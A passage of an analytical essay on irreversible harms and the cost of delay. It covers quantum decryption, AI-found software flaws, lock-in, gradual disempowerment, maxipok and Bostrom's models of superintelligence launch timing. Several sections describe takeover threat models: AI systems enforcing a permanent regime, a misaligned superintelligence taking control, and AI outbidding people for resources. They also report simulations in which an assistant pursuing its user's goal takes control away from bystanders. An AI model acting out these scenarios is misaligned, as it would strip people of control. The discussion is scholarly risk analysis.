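It is less clear how often people make this mistake. In a 2017 American survey experiment by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, learning about carbon removal made some people see climate change as less of a threat, which slightly lowered their support for cutting emissions. Christine Merk and colleagues found the reverse in Germany with a different technology, spraying reflective particles to cool the planet. People who learned about it bought more carbon offsets than others did. Neither experiment tested governments, which have a stronger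 motive to believe in future removal because it lets them put off unpopular decisions.

### Secrets copied today

Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve quickly. An eavesdropper who cannot read a message today can copy it and wait for such a machine. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, and organisations are now switching to them. The switch protects later messages but not the copies that eavesdroppers already hold.

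The cryptographer Michele Mosca described the problem with three numbers: *x*, the years a message must stay secret; *y*, the years an organisation needs to switch to quantum-resistant encryption; and *z*, the years until someone has a quantum computer that can break current encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some messages will be exposed while they still need to be secret.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 40 years, the hospital needs 5 years to switch to new encryption, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 12 years away. A record copied today will stay secret for 12 years and be exposed for the other 28. A record copied just before the switch will stay secret for only 7 years. Records sent after the switch will be safe for the full 40, as long as the new encryption holds. Switching a year earlier would protect one more year of records,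 while a better encryption method invented in year 12 would protect none of the records already copied.

The size of this harm is hard to predict because spies do not announce what they store and many secrets lose their value with time. In one precedent, from the Second World War, Soviet officials encrypted telegrams with reused pages from codes that were secure only if each page was used once. American codebreakers kept the telegrams, worked on them from 1943 to 1980 in a project called Venona, and eventually read all or part of about 3,000. Fresh pages could protect later telegrams but not those already in American files.

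The outcome was much better for HAWK, an experimental scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) recounts that an international team, including researchers at the university, had designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had come through two years of expert review.

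In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the number of steps an attacker needs from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the paper was published, according to the news site PostQuantum.com.

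No working system relied on HAWK, so nobody lost anything. The new tool arrived before the harm could begin, which is what advocates of deferral hope for. Signatures are also easier to replace than secrets. If companies had already adopted HAWK, attackers could have forged signatures, but only until everyone switched to another scheme.

### Flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

Software flaws seem like an ideal problem for better tools, since a patch can remove a flaw completely. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to search important software for flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic keeps a public count of these flaws for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

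| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, and under 2 per cent of everything on the list. The share of reported flaws patched was up from 6 per cent (97 of 1,596) in May, when Openwall (2026) quoted the same dashboard. But the number of reports still waiting for a patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers patched roughly 100 flaws a month over that period. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the waiting reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

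VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixed flaws. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, both numbers are genuine. The 629 includes every flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 includes only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger.

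The choice of count matters most for the trend. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found only 15 new fixes in the ledger since September, compared with almost 12,000 new findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that the dashboard had shown 421 patches in September, so on the broader count about 208 were new. On either count, the models found flaws much faster than people fixed them.

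Anthropic describes human review as the "rate limiting step". Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer has to check the report and change the code without breaking anything else. To save time, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, which leaves the checking to them. When it sent 34 reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the project decided that 19 were not security flaws, according to VulnCheck. Some of the waiting reports will therefore never need a patch.

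Maintainers also rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave 51.3 per cent those ratings.

Companies with paid security teams seem to be coping better. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that the software firm Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. More staff, or AI that writes reliable patches, may shorten the queue elsewhere too. The next delay would be installation, since a patch protects only people who install it.

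So far, the damage from the delay appears small. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. But many other people are now searching for flaws with similar tools, and an attacker who finds one can use it without waiting for a maintainer to agree.

### What the repairs have in common

| Harm | What people have restored or can restore | How long it takes | What they cannot recover |
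|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | The ozone layer, mostly by letting it recover | 79 years from treaty to full Antarctic recovery | The health and lives of people with extra skin cancers |
| Leaded petrol | Low lead levels in children born later | 98 years from first sale to last | Ability lost in childhood |
| Climate overshoot | Lower temperatures, if removal works at scale | Many decades | Lost species, and coastlines for centuries |
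| Copied encrypted data | Secrecy for new messages | Years to switch | Secrecy of messages already copied |
| Software flaws | Secure code | Days to years per flaw | Whatever attackers took before the patch |

In all five cases, later action has been better at ending the harm than at reversing it. The ozone layer has come closest to full restoration because a natural process makes new ozone. No similar process restores a child's lost ability or the secrecy of leaked information. A planner who expects a later tool to repair something should therefore ask whether the damaged thing can renew itself once the cause is gone. If it can't, the tool will have to rebuild it, which none of these repairs has yet done on a large scale.

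Chemistry limits how fast the ozone layer can recover, while lead pollution continued because the world took decades to adopt unleaded fuels it already had. Much better research, which AI may soon provide, would have helped little in either case. It might help a great deal with carbon removal, where cost is a large part of the problem.

Five cases are too few to establish a general success rate, and these five are not a random selection. They are famous, so they are probably worse than average. People who deal with a danger early leave little for historians to study, and few would have heard of HAWK if it had failed an internal test. The record may therefore make repair look harder than it is.

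For the largest harms, the bias runs in the opposite direction and makes later tools look more reliable than they are. Every harm in the table left plenty of people alive to study it, but nobody would be left to record that a tool came too late to prevent extinction. Suppose 100 planets each rely on a later tool to stop something that would kill everyone, and on 40 of them the tool comes too late. Historians on the other 60 will find that such tools have always arrived in time.

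Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since argued that it does not. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that late tools always stop this kind of danger and that they stop it half the time. The planner then learns that humanity has survived three such dangers. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the first view becomes eight times as likely as the second, because humanity would have had only a one in eight chance of surviving under the second. If survival does not count, because nobody could have observed anything else, the two views remain equally likely.

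The dispute makes little difference to these five cases, since none of them was likely to kill everyone. Whichever side is right, planners have no comparable past successes to help them judge whether a later tool would stop an engineered pathogen or a hostile superintelligence.

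## Which harms short of extinction can become permanent?

A harm that leaves most people alive can still become permanent if they lose the ability to act together to undo it. The ozone layer is recovering because people noticed the damage, agreed on a treaty and mostly kept to it. People could lose the ability to act together through lock-in, when power, values or institutions become extremely hard to change, or gradually, as many smaller harms weaken the institutions that would otherwise repair the damage.

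### How a society could lose the ability to change course

Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies the same forever, and all have failed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says they failed partly because they died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not prevent every rebellion, invasion or surprise. He thinks advanced AI could remove these obstacles within decades.

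A government far stronger than all the others could try to make its constitution permanent by training an AI system to enforce it and putting that system in charge of the police and army, which might by then consist largely of machines. It could store copies of the system in many places, so that no accident would destroy them all, and reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted from its aims. MacAskill takes this argument from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Today a bad law can lose its force because judges reinterpret it or officers refuse to carry it out, but machines trained to enforce the original text would do neither.

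A leader's death also gives a society a chance to change course, because the next leader may want something different. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind, or training an AI to imitate it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Stalin would then have had no successor, and nobody inside the government would have disagreed with him. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar effect.

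Even rulers who die could control what comes after them by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose goals their makers will choose. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens built to support the regime. A democracy could lock in its values unintentionally if it gave every new mind the moral views of the day and so lost the fresh thinking that new generations bring. People might also alter themselves. A religious zealot could choose to become unable to doubt, so that no later evidence would change that person's mind.

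Concentrated power removes outside pressure to change. Governments often change because rivals defeat or outperform them, but a world government would have no rivals. A world dictator could still decide to step down, but would never have to listen to an opposing argument. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to seize such power are more likely than average to be cruel.

The first division of property in space might be permanent. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims it first can keep it, and nobody can force a fairer division later. A first-come rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks the claims could start surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technological progress. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes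 to every star system in our galaxy and to other galaxies.

A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can expect to hold power for only ten years but use that time to secure another twenty, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on the chance of failure at each step. If that chance is always 20 per cent, the regime has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten steps, or 10,230 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance starts at 20 per cent but halves at each step, the regime has about a 65 per cent chance of never falling.

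### Reasons to doubt that lock-in would last

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agrees that technology could remove most of the things that have made societies unstable, but he is less sure that it would end competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad. Competition might end if one country gained an enormous lead from AI, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend. On Earth, though, castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found better weapons.

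However, competition would not necessarily keep the future open. The economist Robin Hanson disputes MacAskill's account of lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on his blog Overcoming Bias, which had earlier criticised Karnofsky on the same subject. As Karnofsky describes that criticism, competing populations would grow until almost everyone had to work constantly to survive. Power could keep changing hands in such a world, but nobody could live differently without risking their survival.

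Enforcement by AI also depends on solving alignment. A government can't trust an AI system to uphold a constitution for a million years if it can't get one to pursue its aims reliably for a year. A system that keeps learning might come to understand a word such as "liberty" differently, and the stored copy of the original system would need to learn about the new world before it could judge the change. Better alignment would make an AI takeover less likely, but it could make lock-in by people easier.

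Karnofsky argues that a society able to lock itself in could eventually do so even after refusing many times, because it needs to agree only once. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of the next hundred would do so would be about 63 per cent.

Nobody has direct evidence about states that last millions of years. Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his argument. MacAskill is not confident either, but guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the future will be. He expects most of that reduction to come from events other than human extinction or AI taking power.

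### When repairable losses add up

Lock-in requires somebody, or some AI system, to hold a great deal of power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a hypothetical "accumulative" catastrophe that requires no such power, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a single abrupt event, such as a misaligned superintelligence taking control, ends humanity or its prospects.

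Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments with crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Engineers know how to restart a power grid, just as the Mississippi medical centre's staff knew how to restore its records. But they need spare parts, working telephones and safe streets, and in this scenario they lose all three at the same time as the power.

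A model with invented numbers shows how repairable losses can become permanent. Suppose a society suffers 9 units of damage a year and can repair 10. Each unit left unrepaired at the end of a year reduces the next year's repair capacity by half a unit, because it keeps some repairers from working. The table shows the unrepaired damage after one bad year.

| Years after the shock | Extra damage of 2 units | Extra damage of 4 units |
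|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 27.6 |

The society recovers from the smaller shock within two years. After the larger one, the unrepaired damage keeps growing, and by the ninth year nobody can repair anything. The tipping point is a backlog of 2 units of unrepaired damage. If ordinary damage had been 8 units a year instead of 9, the society would have recovered from both shocks, so reducing everyday, repairable harms can sometimes prevent a permanent one.

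Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Bostrom requires anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain why recovery would fail, and a scenario in which institutions fail for a few decades does not explain that.

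She also accepts that her hypothesis makes prediction difficult, but thinks this is a reason to monitor how risks combine. She proposes that separate bodies watch different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Nobody yet knows what levels of damage should concern these bodies.

### Losing influence without a collapse

People could also lose control while the economy is doing well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Companies and countries that insist on keeping people involved may lose out to those that don't.

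One of their examples shows how an attempt at repair can do further damage:

1. AI systems replace most workers, who lose their wages. This loss is repairable, because the economy is producing more than ever and the government can share out the proceeds.
2. The government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People are no longer poor, but the government now supports them instead of the other way round.
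3. Because it no longer relies on their work or taxes, it has less reason to listen to them. It can automate the police and army too, so it needs fewer people who might refuse an order.
4. If a later government cuts the payments or cancels elections, people have little left with which to resist.

To illustrate the third step with invented figures, suppose a government raises 70 of every 100 units of revenue from people's work and spending. A strike by half the population would cost it 35 units. If people provided only 5 units and AI companies the other 95, the same strike would cost it 2.5 units.

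Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have hardly any say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet even basic needs. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, which is a reason not to leave everything except alignment until later.

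The best real-world evidence for the third step comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states", which rely less on taxing their citizens and can be less responsive to them. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a state relies less on taxes. Oil states also still need people to staff their ministries and armies, so we cannot infer from them what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

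*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) offers even less direct evidence about permanent harm. In its simulations, an AI assistant that helped one user often left a bystander with less control. When the assistant could intervene directly, this happened in 96 per cent of the simulated settings if it tried to work out and pursue the user's goal, and in 27 per cent if it tried to increase the user's own ability to act. The simulations did not include institutions or test whether the bystander could regain control.

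*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations between people and language models for signs that people are adopting distorted beliefs or values that are not their own. Relying on a model's advice is not by itself such a sign. The paper treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and widespread condition, which might follow if teams of people and AI with skewed values outcompeted everyone else.

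*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models why people might keep delegating work to AI even after they notice a problem. In the model, a person's gain depends on the quality of the result divided by the effort, plus a bonus for using the same methods as everyone else. Suppose a person working alone achieves a quality of 0.9 with one unit of effort. Delegating to AI takes half a unit, but as more people delegate and fewer check for errors, quality falls to 0.6. Even without the bonus, delegating still scores 1.2, compared with 0.9 for working alone, so nobody has a reason to stop.

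### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies that slide towards disaster without serious resistance, through feedback loops that only make things worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers did the same in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters drew attention to their demands about AI by striking in 2023. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier ones.

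In the model of repair, the outcome depends on whether damage prevents more repair than it prompts. If each unit of unrepaired damage still stops half a unit of repair but also alarms people into adding 0.6 units, the society recovers from the larger shock within three years.

Jedlička's history supports only part of his case. It shows that people resist, but he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but argue that AI may help governments predict protests and stop them early. Resistance would have the best chance before AI can do this, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers.

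Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is "global and permanent", but the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers in very different ways. If people lost control in one of them, the others might learn from the mistake. The loss would become global only if competition pushed all of them in the same direction. But Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major conflicts, and these could destroy institutions too.

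Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring whether human influence is falling by tracking labour's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. To judge whether the loss was still reversible, we would also need to know whether people could resume making these decisions, which could be tested by, for example, running a ministry or a bank without AI for a month.

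### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

Most of these outcomes would leave a future of some value, possibly quite a lot. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that this is a problem for maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They split the benefit of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it. Changing these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁ brings a gain of

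(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. Maxipok includes only the first.

In their main example, small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If a good future is worth 100 units, the gain is

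0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4

Maxipok recommends the world government, although it makes the expected future worse.

The rule would still work well if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, and nothing people did could lead to one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine three arguments for it:

- Any society that is good enough to survive may improve until it is nearly ideal. They answer that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might not care.
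- There may be a limit to how good a future can be, which most surviving societies would come close to reaching. They answer that there seems to be no similar limit to how bad a future can be, so bad futures would still vary enormously.
- The best use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so that any future without it is almost worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this.

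Even if the last argument is right, different groups may control different parts of space. If a quarter of all resources went to groups that used them in the best way and the rest produced almost nothing, the future would have about a quarter of its possible value. Raising that share to 30 per cent would be a large improvement, even though it prevented no catastrophe. The example is most convincing if there are only a few groups, because with millions their differences might average out and no single group's share would matter much.

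MacAskill and Assadi argue that lock-in, which can also have lasting effects, is at least as likely this century as extinction. MacAskill also doubts that human extinction would end civilisation permanently. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build one. Preventing human extinction would then more often affect who lives in this part of the universe than whether anyone does.

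### A rule of thumb and its rivals

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one case in which following it is a mistake does not refute it. MacAskill and Assadi test a much stricter version: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at preventing existential catastrophe. The world government example counts against that version. But to replace the rule of thumb, they would need to show that people who followed another rule would usually do better.

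They suggest avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that happen. They want people to work on every event where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth, including decisions about the rights of digital minds and the division of outer space. This approach covers more of what matters, but it is harder to put into practice. Rival governments can agree that they don't want their people to die in a pandemic, but they are unlikely to agree on which values should last forever.

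A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, points out that maxipok is not easy to apply either. People who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whether to slow its development or to keep developing it and solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system.

Part of the disagreement is about how much of the future's value a loss must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe. Some defenders of maxipok expect most harmful lock-ins to destroy more than 90 per cent, which would make them existential catastrophes that the rule already covers. A lock-in that destroyed 60 per cent would count under Greaves's definition if her threshold α were 50 per cent, but not if α were 90 per cent. The two sides would give different advice mainly about losses below the threshold, such as the 5 per cent loss in the example of the world government.

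### When the safeguard is permanent

Preventing one permanent harm can cause another. Suppose a world government stops terrorists by monitoring everyone's purchases, messages and movements. MacAskill expects leaders to have strong reasons to build such a system during a period of rapid change, because it would protect the public from new weapons and the leaders' own power from rivals.

The example counts only this century's risk, but whether the monitoring system is worth having depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose bioterrorism carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each century until the danger passes, all other causes carry a 0.1 per cent risk, and monitoring removes the risk from bioterrorism but makes life 5 per cent worse. The table shows the expected value of the future, in centuries of unmonitored life.

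| Policy | Danger passes after one century | Danger never passes |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 989 | 90 |
| Permanent monitoring | 949 | 949 |
| Monitoring for one century only | 999 | 91 |
| Monitoring for as long as the danger lasts | 999 | 949 |

If the danger never passes, permanent monitoring is worth far more than none, and maxipok is the right rule to follow. But if the danger passes after a century, permanent monitoring is the worst choice in the table. People who don't know how long the danger will last should want a system they can keep or end once they find out.

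Surveillance is unusually hard to end. A government that can find a terrorist cell can also find the organisers of a campaign against surveillance. If no attack happens for fifty years, officials can say that the system is working, and critics cannot show that it has become unnecessary without switching it off. The officials may be sincere, and they may also be right, in which case ending the system would expose everyone to the risk of extinction.

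MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should expire unless governments renew them. A surveillance law that expired in the same way would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep it. This would work only if the people voting on renewal were free to refuse, so the system would have to exempt legislators, judges and journalists, and a terrorist could use the same exemption to hide. The system would also need human operators, or machines that reliably shut down when the law expired.

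## Is delay itself an irreversible harm?

Delay is another safeguard that can do permanent harm. If a government holds back a technology until it is safer, people go without its benefits in the meantime. Sometimes the benefits only arrive late, as when a town gets cheap electricity five years later than it could have. But the loss is permanent for patients who die waiting for a new treatment.

In the earlier examples of quasi-option value, waiting was the reversible choice. A government can allow a technology next year that it refused this year, but it cannot undo what happens in the meantime. The objection that delay is itself irreversible is strongest for superintelligence, which might cure most diseases and even reverse ageing. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could save half of them, each year of delay would mean 31 million deaths that it could have prevented.

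### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns this objection into a series of models. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a patient who will die of severe heart disease without the operation. He finds this more accurate than some writers' comparison to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. He takes a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

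In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

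(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 97 per cent is the level of risk at which launching superintelligence stops raising average life expectancy. When a reader in the online discussion of the paper took it as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that this reading would be highly misleading. The mistake is easy to make, because the paper's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The model values a person's thousandth year as much as their fortieth, and it does not include the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

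### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom's next model lets people choose when to launch. Safety research reduces the risk of a fatal launch by a fixed fraction each year, but about 2.5 per cent of people die each year while they wait. From his equations, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. If research cuts it by 50 per cent a year, they should wait until it falls to 3.4 per cent.

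A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but does not change the risk at which people should launch. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight months from a starting risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. In the second case, about a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch. Waiting would still raise average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, because the launch would be much safer.

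Research that cuts the risk very quickly or very slowly favours an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research cuts it by 90 per cent a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. If research cuts it by 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

Bostrom then adds three refinements cumulatively. The table shows how they change the best length of delay for three combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress.

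| Model | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | None |
| And extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting future years of life is a reason to launch later. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year today. Most of the 1,400 years therefore count for very little, while the risk of dying soon counts almost in full.

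By contrast, a better life after launch favours launching earlier, because each year of waiting is a year of worse life as well as a year of risk. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

The last refinement accounts for most people's refusal to take a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it. Bostrom uses the same family of utility functions as the economists who study learning and irreversibility, with a γ of 0.26 taken from research on how people value length of life. Someone with this γ would want about a 60 per cent chance of winning before accepting the bet. The refinement makes people wait longer, but they still accept large risks, launching at 17.9, 20.6 and 47.9 per cent in the three cases in the table.

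Economists often use values of γ above 1 for decisions about consumption. At those values, immediate death is infinitely bad in this family of functions, so nobody would accept an immediate launch with any risk. Bostrom's evidence for his lower figure comes from questions about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value a life of 1,400 years.

### Fast development, then a short pause

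In the models so far, safety research progresses steadily. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow after that, as researchers run out of easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready now but has a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone. Research first cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, to about 14 per cent, and then by 25 per cent over the next year, to about 10.5 per cent. For the following five years the risk falls by only 5 per cent a year, and Bostrom finds that waiting is no longer worthwhile, so the best pause is 1.3 years. The best pause is also 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, but it is 6.3 years if the risk starts at 80 per cent.

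The burst of progress can also be a reason to build the system sooner. Suppose the system will be ready in five years, and research cuts the 20 per cent risk by 5 per cent a year until then. If nobody can speed up development, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system is ready, and launch after 5.8 years at a risk of about 9.4 per cent. If developers can build the system immediately, the best plan is to build it now, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5 per cent. The second plan adds about one percentage point of risk but brings the launch forward by four and a half years.

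Bostrom also adds safety tests, which let people decide when to launch as they learn more. The planner starts out not knowing whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between. A new test takes place each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. The chance of failing it equals the remaining risk, so a system with an 80 per cent risk fails four times in five.

Tests can delay the launch or bring it forward. In the scenario where the system is ready now, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If research after the initial burst is twice as fast, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and increase the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. In both scenarios the planner does about 3 per cent better overall, because dangerous systems wait longer than safe ones. Bostrom warns that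 tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

He advises developing the system quickly, then being ready to pause briefly before using it at full scale, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." But he adds that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, since nobody controls the launch date and a badly run pause could make things worse. Developers might continue in secret or move to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance abruptly when the pause ended. The system for enforcing a pause could also be used to oppress people.

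A pause might also never end. Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may find its own reasons to wait a little longer. A permanent ban would be a lock-in too, and everyone who could have benefited would never get the chance. He prefers a pause in which a leading company gives up some of its lead, because that pause ends when competitors catch up. But he concedes that the leaders are now so close that such a pause would last a few months at most.

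### How many deaths would delay cause?

The models overestimate how many people would die during a short delay. A yearly death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right life expectancy, but it implies 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. The real figure is about 62 million, or 0.8 per cent of the population, because most people alive today are decades from death. Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate moves many of those later deaths into the next few years.

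This correction greatly changes the best launch date. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent in the formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6.4 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, that takes nearly 11 years instead of eight months. The true wait is slightly shorter because today's population would age in the meantime. The correction is smaller if life after launch is also better. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a life twice as good, the best choice is to wait a little over two years instead of launching at once.

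The average also doesn't show the conflict between old and young. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after launch, so waiting a year does not add to that person's risk of dying. In the same example, a 20-year-old who cared only about life expectancy would want to wait more than 20 years. An 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year would accept a launch with a risk of about 32 per cent. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

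Others doubt the medical gains. Bostrom acknowledges that if superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold in the simple model would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. The gains might also be large but uncertain. With a 10 per cent chance of reaching 1,400 years and no gain otherwise, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold about 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, the threshold would be about 25 per cent. The simple model therefore rules out a large risk only if someone strongly doubts the medical gains.

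Even if the treatments work, trials and delivery could take years, as Bostrom notes for AI just short of superintelligence. But in his models, the death rate drops as soon as the launch succeeds. Readers also asked who would receive the treatments. If only a few thousand billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the world's average life expectancy would barely change, and everyone else would have taken the risk without benefiting.

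Better medicine might also arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which death rates fall to the post-launch level once a system is ready but before anyone launches it. If the system is ready now, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, it is 14.9 years. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, so his main results in effect assume it will not happen.

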